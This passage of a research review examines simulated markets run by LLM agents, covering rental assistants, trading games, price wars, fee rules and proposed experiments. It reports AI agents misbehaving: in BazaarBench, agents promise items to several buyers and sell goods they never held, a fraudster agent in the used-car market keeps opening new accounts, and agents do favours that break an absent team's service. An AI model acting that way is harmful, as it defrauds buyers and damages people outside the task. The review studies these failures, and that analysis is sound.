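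One simulation had 15 sellers and 5,000 buyers who made all five checks. When the marketplace recorded which check a seller had failed, buyers were still willing to consider an average of 13.3 sellers at the end, compared with 6.7 when it recorded only the overall result. Thorough checks can also raise prices, because each seller that passes them has fewer suitable rivals.

All buyers in the model have the same search costs, so it doesn't directly show what happens to people without agents. They could benefit if their needs are similar to those of people with agents and the marketplace shows them what those agents have learned. Lucier and colleagues note that early adopters may differ from everyone else, which would make their searches less useful to others.

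### A rental market with half the customers assisted

Huang and Xiao tested the fee prediction in a simulation where language models play 200 renters and six rental companies. Each renter has errands to run and pays $120 for taxis if they don't get a car. The companies advertise a daily rate near $70, below their cost of $80, and make up the difference through two charges in a twenty-clause contract. The first is a refuelling charge of up to $15 if the car comes back short of fuel, which only the renter can avoid, by stopping to refuel. The second is an add-on of up to $12 that applies unless someone cancels it online before a deadline, which an assistant can do.

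Each market ran for eight periods without assistants. Huang and Xiao then copied it, leaving one copy unchanged and giving half the renters an assistant in others. In some copies the companies could respond by changing their rates, fees and contracts, and in others they had to keep their existing terms. All the copies used the same renters and the same random events, so comparing them separates the effect of the assistants from the effect of the companies' response. Twenty renters never had an assistant in any copy, and their spending shows the effect on non-users.

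The assistants helped mainly by completing tasks that renters often failed to do themselves. Unassisted renters read the terms on 82.5 per cent of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel for them, renters cancelled in time on 97 per cent. These assistants saved renters $13.70 a day when the companies' terms stayed fixed, and $8.70 a day after the companies adapted. About $5 of the $8.70 came from cheaper rentals, and $3.70 came from having a car on days when renters would otherwise have needed taxis.

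Before running these markets, Huang and Xiao used a simpler version to forecast that unassisted renters would pay $3.60 a day more. In that version, renters and companies followed fixed rules based on the language models' measured behaviour. In the 30 markets with language models, unassisted renters paid an average of only $0.38 more on daily spending of about $100, with a margin of error from $0.56 less to $1.32 more.

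The companies raised their daily rate by $4.40 but also cut their fees, and both changes applied to everyone. Unassisted renters paid for the add-on in 30 fewer of every 100 rentals. At the maximum price of $12, that saved them an average of $3.60 per rental, which would offset most of the rate increase. The companies recovered only about 55 per cent of their lost fee revenue, so much of the adopters' saving came at the companies' expense.

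The result is less settled than it appears from the average. In the ten markets Huang and Xiao originally planned, unassisted renters paid $1.71 more, plus or minus $1.61, which is a small but detectable burden. In the twenty markets they added later, unassisted renters paid $0.28 less, plus or minus $1.14.

Huang and Xiao include those twenty markets in their main result, but they write in their discussion of limitations that the markets were still running when they submitted the paper. The combined figure of $0.38 is exactly the average expected from the two sets of markets, so the sentence about unfinished runs is probably left over from an earlier draft. If it isn't, only the ten original markets are complete, and they suggest a modest loss for people without assistants.

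### Badges and obstruction

The companies could also make the add-on harder to cancel. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time on just 13 per cent of rentals. Phone-only cancellation could protect a company's fees almost completely, and Huang and Xiao think regulators should pay particular attention to it.

Few companies in the main simulation did this, because they would have lost a verified transparency badge. To qualify, a company had to list both charges openly and not obstruct cancellation. The badge was worth about $6.50 to a renter and $2 to an assistant, and on average 5.6 of the six companies had one. Its value to unassisted renters is encouraging, since it means they could reward honest companies without an agent. But these renters read the contract on most days, and a badge may do less for people who rarely look at terms.

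### The burden depends on the fees at stake

Huang and Xiao compared seven versions of the market. In some, fixed rules replaced the language models that played the renters or companies. In others, a second family of language models played some or all of the roles. The researchers measured how much unassisted renters paid in fees before anyone had an assistant, and how their total spending changed once others had one.

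| Version of the market | Daily fees before assistants | Change in unassisted renters' daily spending |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based renters who don't read terms, language-model companies | $14.60 | +$5.60 (range includes zero) |
| Rule-based renters and companies (the forecast) | $12.70 | +$3.60 ± $0.34 |
| Language-model renters and companies (the main result) | $12.70 | +$0.38 ± $0.94 |
| Language-model renters, rule-based companies | Roughly halved | +$1.30 ± $5.20 |
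| Second model family in every role | $2 to $6 | −$4.70 ± $2.00 |
| Second model family as companies only | $2 to $6 | −$2.70 ± $6.20 |
| Main market, with fees set by a pricing tool | $2 to $6 | −$2.60 ± $4.60 |

Unassisted renters tended to lose where fees were high and gain where fees were low. This fits the theory, since a company that collects little from an add-on has little to recover when assistants cancel it. But only two of the seven changes, the forecast's $3.60 loss and the $4.70 saving with the second model family, are clearly different from zero. The versions also differ in several ways at once, so the pattern can't prove that fees caused the difference.

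The size of the fees doesn't fully explain the burden either. The forecast and the main market both started with $12.70 in fees, but the burden was almost ten times as large in the forecast. Companies in both dropped most of their fees, but those in the forecast raised the daily rate by $9.60, compared with $4.40 in the main market. Removing hidden fees therefore doesn't guarantee that unassisted customers pay less overall.

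### Letting a pricing tool set the fees

In the main simulation, every company had a pricing tool that recommended the most profitable rate and fees, based on what its own customers had been paying. The companies followed the tool's fee recommendations only about a quarter of the time. In six markets, Huang and Xiao announced that the tool's fees would apply automatically. The companies could still choose how to display their charges and could adjust the daily rate within limits.

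The share of periods in which a company charged no fees rose from 19 to 89 per cent. The tool stopped recommending charges that too many customers avoided, and the companies began proposing the same fees as the tool in 99 per cent of cases. Because assistants had fewer fees to cancel, the amount they saved each user over the whole run fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day. Renters with assistants paid $3.80 a day more than when companies set the fees, while the same renters without assistants paid $1.50 less. An operator who wants to reduce the disadvantage of shopping without an agent might find this appealing.

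The effect on the twenty renters who never had an assistant is much less clear. With the rule, they saved a further $2.30 a day over the whole run, plus or minus $4.30. In the final eight periods, the saving was $3.40, plus or minus $6.60. Six markets were too few to show whether the rule helped these renters.

### How much the simulated renters resemble people

The simulated renters read contracts far more often than people do. Huang and Xiao cite a study that tracked online shoppers, of whom only 0.1 to 1 per cent opened a software licence. They had planned to disqualify language models that read too much, but both model families failed this screening test. They continued under a fallback plan they had set in advance, which limits their conclusions to a population that reads the terms but often fails to act on them.

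Customers who read terms give companies a reason to keep fees low. In the version where renters didn't read the terms, fees were highest, the estimated burden on unassisted renters was largest, and companies obstructed cancellation about half the time. The burden estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive, but it suggests that the main result may understate the risk for real customers.

The companies set fees differently when a different model played them, and the study covers only a few model families. Prices were still moving by about $2.10 per period at the end, so the market hadn't settled. The companies never knew which renters had assistants, so they couldn't charge the others more. Huang and Xiao gave assistants to half the renters and didn't test the case where only a small minority has none, which is where the fee calculation predicts the largest losses.

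### A trading game with people

*Choose Your Agent* reports an experiment with 243 people who played a trading game in groups of three. Players held chips of different colours, and each colour was worth a different private amount to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade.

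Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate chose and made the move itself. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could always ignore the AI, and they couldn't see whether others were using it.

The researchers scored each player's gain as a share of the most the whole group could have earned. In an earlier study of the same game without AI, players averaged 0.179. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer averaged 0.218, about 22 per cent more. Players who did use it averaged slightly less, at 0.201. Non-users in Advisor games did slightly worse than the players in the earlier study, and those in Coach games did slightly better, but neither difference was significant.

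One explanation is that the Delegate proposed better swaps than people did, so everyone had better offers to accept. People tended to propose small, even exchanges, while swaps proposed with the AI's help were usually larger and created more value for the two traders. According to the paper's introduction, the benefit to other players is robust.

But its own analysis doesn't support such a strong claim. The p-value for the non-users' gain was 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rose to 0.16 after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. Players also chose whether to use the Delegate, so the non-users may have gained because they were better traders. The Advisor games give some reason to suspect this, because they produced almost as many AI-assisted trades as the Delegate games, 158 against 160, and those trades were nearly as valuable. If good AI offers were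 enough to help non-users, they should have helped in the Advisor games too.

The comparison with players from the earlier study adds uncertainty because the two groups took part at different times. Players also didn't know that AI might be behind an offer. If they had, they might have been more suspicious and turned down swaps that would have helped them. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people who bargain without AI will necessarily lose to those who use it. To measure the effect on non-users properly, researchers would have to decide at random who uses the Delegate.

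### The outsiders that nobody measured

The unassisted renters and the non-users in the trading game are both inside the market. Other people's deals affect the renters, mainly through prices. The non-users in the trading game often made deals directly with AI users and could refuse any offer they disliked. A player left out of a swap is closer to an outsider. The final score includes the swap's effect on that player, but doesn't separate it from the player's own trading gains.

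Neither study includes anyone who never rents or trades. In the rental market, assistants almost eliminated the days when their users failed to get a car. That may have put more rental cars and fewer taxis on the road, but the simulation leaves out the effects of exhaust on neighbours and of traffic on other drivers. Neither study models assistants' messages slowing down a server that other people need, and the goods in the trading game are chips, which can't injure anyone.

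These results can therefore help an operator decide whether to protect customers without agents from higher prices, but not how to protect people like the workers in the factory case.

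## Which market rules have been tested on AI agents, and how far can the results be trusted?

A researcher who builds a simulated market chooses who is in it, so she could include the factory workers and record every injury. But the main test markets for LLM agents contain only traders. Magentic Marketplace (Bansal and colleagues), the simulated restaurant market described earlier, matches customers' agents with businesses. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) covers price wars and fraud. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a second-hand market in which every agent can both buy and sell for its owner.

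| Study | Who trades | What the researchers measure | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Agents of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses | What customers gain | Businesses, and everyone outside the market |
| Karten and colleagues | Five firms' agents and 50 scripted customers, or 12 agents selling cars to 12 others | Firms' survival and profit, price stability, detection of fraud | Customers who overpay, and everyone outside the market |
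| Wang and colleagues | 100 agents with goods taken from eBay listings | Unsafe conduct, completed deals, earnings | Everyone outside the market |

### Long lists and fast replies

When Bansal and colleagues gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest gain customers could have made. Customers gained less with ordinary keyword search. Lengthening the list of results from three businesses to a hundred cut their gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed of reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

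This could matter to outsiders, although the study didn't look at them. If the fastest reply wins, every business has a reason to answer every query immediately, and the traffic can slow the server for other people. Showing three results instead of a hundred might reduce that traffic, and in this simulation it would also have helped customers. A fee on messages might therefore hurt shoppers less than expected, at least with these models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

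### Price wars and false sellers

In "The Crash", a price war simulated by Karten and colleagues, five firms sell the same good for a simulated year. Each unit costs them $1, and each customer buys from the cheapest firm she sees. The firms can undercut one another until they sell below cost and go bankrupt, and a survivor can then raise its price. When each customer saw three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash failed, and the final price was 3.4 times the cost. With GPT 5.4, 67 per cent failed, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did. Each figure comes from three runs, or 15 firms.

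The proposed remedy is a "Stabilizing Firm", which is instructed never to sell below cost or follow its competitors' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, giving three of the five firms this instruction kept failures to between 13 and 20 per cent. When customers saw all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed even if every firm had the instruction.

The bankruptcies don't show how much damage below-cost pricing did, because firms that sell too little can fail without it. Karten and colleagues blame the bankruptcies on undercutting, which gets worse when customers can compare more prices. But each firm in the simulation also loses 5 per cent of its cash and $2 in overheads every day, so one that starts with $500 and sells nothing goes bankrupt on day 51, whatever its prices. If every customer sees all five firms, the cheapest may take nearly every sale while the other four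 run out of money. That alone could produce a failure rate of 80 per cent.

In "The Lemon Market", agents sell used cars, and one fraudster controls several seller accounts. It advertises poor cars as better ones, and when bad reviews pull an account's rating down, it abandons the account and opens another. With nine of the twelve accounts, the fraudster took 10 to 17 per cent of all revenue, depending on which model the buyers used. The remedy is again an instruction, which tells buyers to check each price against the description and the seller's reputation. With six false accounts, this cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30 per cent. An identity check would address the problem more directly, because the fraud depends on opening new accounts, but the study doesn't test any platform rule or fee.

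Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on these markets. In The Crash, the survival rate of competitors without the stabilizing instruction rose from zero to 68 per cent, so the training helped firms other than the one that received it. The trained model came first among 20 models on a combined score, with 0.79 against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That ranking should count for less because the training rewarded much of what the score measures. The score averages price stability, fraud detection, survival and profit. It uses survival to measure welfare and doesn't directly count what customers lose when prices rise. In training, prices settled near $2, twice the cost. Five firms that secretly agreed on that price would score well on price stability, survival and profit.

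### When fraud looks like growth

Wang and colleagues record each item's holder and condition, so they can compare an agent's claims with the facts. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, put a different model in charge of 20 agents, and ran the copy for another week under ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders.

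Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tested sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers. Deadlines raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more of these double promises. When the instructions were to exploit others, the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15 to 33 per cent. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, and most of the increase came from items the sellers had never held.

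An operator that judged this market by completed deals or earnings would have mistaken the fraud for growth. The fraud harmed buyers, not outsiders, but a simulator that can record the true condition of a phone could just as easily record the true risk of a machine guard and who gets hurt.

### The tests closest to pricing harm

Before LLM agents existed, researchers used reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, to train planners that taxed simulated players for the damage they did to one another. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set income taxes for 100 simulated workers. These taxes redistribute money but don't charge anyone for harm. The results show that agents need time to respond to a tax change. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare when it revised the tax every 8 steps, compared with 90 per cent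 when it waited 128 steps.

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, do include a tax on harm. They model nine households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Upstream households take water for their fields first, which leaves less for the fields below and for the fish in the lake at the end. For each pair of neighbours, a household's tax is

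*τ* × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields

If *τ* is 0.25 and each neighbour plans four fields, each pays 0.25 × 8 × 4 = 8 units of money, and a fifth field would cost another 3.25. The model runs for 100 years.

| Tax parameter *τ* | Poorest household's final budget | Richest household's final budget | Economy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 | Mainly farming, by upstream households |
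| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | Farming and fishing by every household |
| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | Farming and fishing by every household |

Even the richest household ends up with more under the tax, because fish remain in the lake. Raising *τ* from 0.25 to 1 brings no further benefit.

No language model faced this tax, though. A standard mathematical solver chose the number of fields, assuming that each household maximises its own payoff. In separate versions, LLMs played the households and were told to be selfish, balanced or altruistic. At least one household ended in debt every time, and Shi and colleagues conclude that instructions alone can't sustain the community. That may be true, but the taxed and LLM versions differ in both the incentive and the decision-maker. Separating the two effects would require LLM households to face the same tax.

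The tax also isn't a precise Pigouvian fee, because neighbours with the same number of fields pay the same amount even though the upstream one takes its water first. The downstream households, unlike the factory workers, are players who can change their own plans.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests harm to people who can't respond. Two LLM agents work on shared software, and when one does the other a favour, the change can break a service that belongs to an absent team, although there is always a harmless way to help. The researchers tried a penalty for harm and two kinds of automatic report, one that listed recent changes when something broke and one that identified the change responsible. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

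| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Report of recent changes | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Report of the change responsible | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The penalty halved the harm, but the agents also helped each other less. The more precise report reduced harm almost as much without making the agents less helpful to each other. This is encouraging for disclosure rules, but the agents had little to gain from the harmful version of a favour, unlike a manufacturer that profits from unsafe guards. The test also used a single model and only 200 tasks per condition, and no money changed hands.

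None of these studies tests a Pigouvian fee on LLM traders, or a VCG auction with a harm term, in a marketplace where the people harmed don't take part. The VCG bidding tests included only effects on other bidders, the reputation-penalty study tested penalties for sellers who misled their own buyers, and the rental simulation tested assistants, badges and a pricing tool.

### How a strong result fell apart

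In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) use their own work to show that even a test of the right rule can give the wrong answer. In their simulation, LLM agents bargain over hotel rooms with extras such as breakfast, a view or late checkout. Zhu and Chang tested two platform rules together. One stopped sellers from learning a guest's budget and urgency, and the other stopped them from forcing extras into the basic package. Total welfare per guest appeared to rise by 87, 35 and 29 units with small, medium and large versions of the same model.

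But the software also gave the group with the rules a better order form. Without the rules, a seller offered one complete package, which the guest could only accept or reject. With them, the seller listed extras separately, and a program picked the best combination for the guest. When Zhu and Chang gave both groups the same form and program, the effects changed to +7, −14 and +24. Only the −14, with the medium model, was clearly different from zero.

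They then retested the four guests who had gained most with the large model, by an average of 229 units. That figure came from a single run per guest under each condition. Over three new runs, the four gained an average of 38, with a margin of error from a loss of 34 to a gain of 109, and one guest lost 68. The first gains were probably mostly luck, because these guests were picked for having the best results in a noisy experiment.

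The simulated sellers also may not have pursued profit in the way the experiment assumed. A seller told to press harder for profit earned 34 units, while one with the standard self-interested instructions earned 58. This comparison covered only three guests, so it doesn't prove that stronger instructions backfire.

Zhu and Chang replaced the LLM sellers with two simple programs to see how the rules would affect sellers whose behaviour was certain.

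| Scripted seller | Change for guests | Change for sellers | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the most profitable offer | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces in extras worth less than they cost | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

Suppose breakfast costs the hotel $8. A seller who knows that a guest values it at $20 will include it and charge $20. The guest gains nothing, but total value rises by $12. A seller who can't learn the guest's budget might ask $25, and the $12 is lost when the guest declines. If the guest values breakfast at $5, forcing it on her reduces total value by $3, and the second rule prevents that. The same rules can therefore help or hurt depending on what sellers do without them. Guests gain 44 units either way, so measuring only their gains would not have shown the difference.

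Zhu and Chang conclude only that their experiment can't show whether the rules fail. Their tests used one family of fairly small models, with the same model as buyer and seller, so other studies may not share these faults. But other studies have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions once, and the rental simulation's estimate changed sign between its first ten markets and the next twenty.

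### The same traders under another rule

A fee that works well in one simulated market could work badly in a market where agents meet and trade differently. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four LLM buyers and four LLM sellers under five trading rules, keeping their values and costs the same each time. Buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120.

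In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and software matches the highest bids with the lowest offers. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own. Chupilkin's study has no outsiders, so the last column is a rough calculation from its averages. It treats the amounts as dollars and assumes that every trade does $30 of harm to someone outside the market and that this harm doesn't change how the agents behave.

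| Trading rule | Share of possible gain | Trades per period | Total gain | Total after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | $106 | $30 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | $86 | $13 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 | $80 | $34 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 | $79 | $37 |
| One-to-one bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | $68 | $10 |

When harm is counted, the call market drops from first to third because it completes the most trades, including some worth less than the harm they do. The best possible total is then $55, which comes from completing only the two most valuable trades. A $30 fee is meant to limit trading to those two, and it might work especially well in a call market, where software does the matching. In one-to-one bargaining, the main problem is that good trades fail, and a fee could make more of them fail.

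The ranking of models also depends on the trading rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 per cent of the possible gain in the call market and 35 per cent in the continuous double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64 and 81 per cent respectively. A researcher who tested only one rule could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either model.

### The same town with another model

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a Nepalese tourist town where 100 LLM agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. Replacing one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with another, gpt-oss-20b, changed all eight outcomes they compared. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and economic actions such as buying food failed more than twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality, but this test used only six pairs of runs and could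 have missed a modest effect.

The results also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two simulated weeks, 21 per cent of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, and after twelve weeks 45 per cent had. Researchers who stopped after two weeks would have reported a nearly fixed class structure.

The simulated businesses hardly ever changed their prices, which is the most worrying result for studying spillovers through prices. Raising the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold increased business revenue 4.6 times, yet owners repriced only 0.3 per cent of menu items. Regmi and colleagues think this is partly because of how they set up the menus. If an operator tested a fee in this town, owners would probably absorb it and the simulation would show no cost to customers, whereas real restaurants would probably pass some of it on.

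### A model that nobody uses

A test can also go out of date when a developer releases a new model, even if no trader adopts that model. In an example from *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them. A regulator picks the bargaining rules that produce the fairest result, on a scale where 1 is perfectly fair.

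| Situation | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, four models available | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Original rules, fifth model released | 0.976 | – | – |
| New rules, fifth model released | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the original rules, Alice would switch to the fifth model and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator changes the rules. Neither party then wants the fifth model, but Alice is better off than before and Bob is worse off. If Alice can arrange the release herself, she benefits without having to use the model.

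Shapira and colleagues looked for this pattern in recorded games between 13 language models. They compared the best rules before and after a model's release more than 50,000 times. Often one party gained and the other lost, and in up to about three in ten of those cases, this happened because the rules changed in response to a model that nobody then used. Letting the regulator ban one model made the pattern more common in every setting. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, for example, the share rose from 25 to 41 per cent.

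After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the rules that had been best were no longer the best. These calculations assume an idealised regulator who knows every payoff and changes the rules after each release. Real regulators are much slower, so they would more often be left with outdated rules. The study measures fairness and efficiency only for the two parties, but a rule chosen to protect a third person could go out of date in the same way.

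### An experiment that would fill the gap

The street auction from earlier would make a good test. In each simulated market, LLM agents for several carriers compete for delivery slots on residential streets and choose between a diesel truck and an electric van. The simulator assigns each carrier a private profit for each slot. The households have no agents, so they can't receive messages or complain.

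| Treatment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No charge | The starting point |
| A notice of the harm, without a charge | Whether information is enough |
| A charge equal to the harm, without a notice | Whether the price is enough |
| The same charge with the notice | Whether they work better together |
| The same charge for every vehicle | Whether any fee would have the same effect |
| Plain VCG auction | What the auction does by itself |
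| VCG auction with a harm term | What counting the harm adds |

Researchers need to test the notice separately from the charge because Choudhury and colleagues found that information could reduce harm about as much as a penalty. If researchers tested only a charge that came with an explanation, they might attribute the explanation's effect to the charge.

The simulator would calculate harm using the vehicle a carrier actually sent and the number of households on the street, not what the carrier claimed. Researchers would report carriers' gains, the operator's revenue, harm to households and any compensation separately, followed by the total. Otherwise they could mistake a transfer from carriers to the operator for protection of the households.

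Every treatment would use the same streets, profits and order forms. Researchers would also run each one with two scripted carriers, one that always maximises profit and one that ignores every charge. They would know in advance what the profit-maximiser should do, so any other result would reveal a fault in the software. The carrier that ignores charges would show how much harm remains if agents don't respond to them.

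Agents in the same market affect one another, so the sample size is the number of markets, not the number of agents. If the effect of a charge varied as much between markets as it did between guests in Zhu and Chang's repeated runs, researchers would need about 47 markets to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect as large as theirs. Running each market three times under each of seven treatments would take 987 runs per model. This estimate is rough because Zhu and Chang's four guests were extreme cases, so researchers should replace it with one from a small pilot before the main experiment.

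### Checks before believing the result

Zhu and Chang propose four checks that a study should pass before anyone uses it to judge a policy. One is that the agents must respond to the incentives the researcher intends. In the delivery experiment, doubling the profit from a slot should make carriers bid more for it. If it doesn't, the study shows how some language models behave, but it can't be used to predict how profit-seeking carriers would react to a fee.

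Only the rule should differ between treatments. Researchers can check this by running the fee software with the fee set to zero. If the results differ from those without the software, something other than the fee is changing the agents' behaviour.

The effect must also be larger than the variation between repeated runs. Researchers should choose the markets before seeing any results and average the repeats of each one, so that three runs of the same market count as one result. The last of the four checks is complete accounting. Zhu and Chang ask researchers to report completed deals, buyers' gains, sellers' profits and total welfare. To judge a rule about spillovers, researchers would also have to count the harm to people who never traded.

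A rule may have an effect even if a check fails. Zhu and Chang call a result invalid when the set-up has a known fault, such as their two order forms, and inconclusive when there is too little evidence. An operator should treat either result as a reason to run a better test.

A result that passes all four checks may still hold only for one model and one way of trading. Researchers should repeat the experiment with at least one other model family and one other trading rule, and continue until the agents' behaviour settles. When a new model is released, they should add it to the choices and rerun the test, even if no carrier has adopted it yet.
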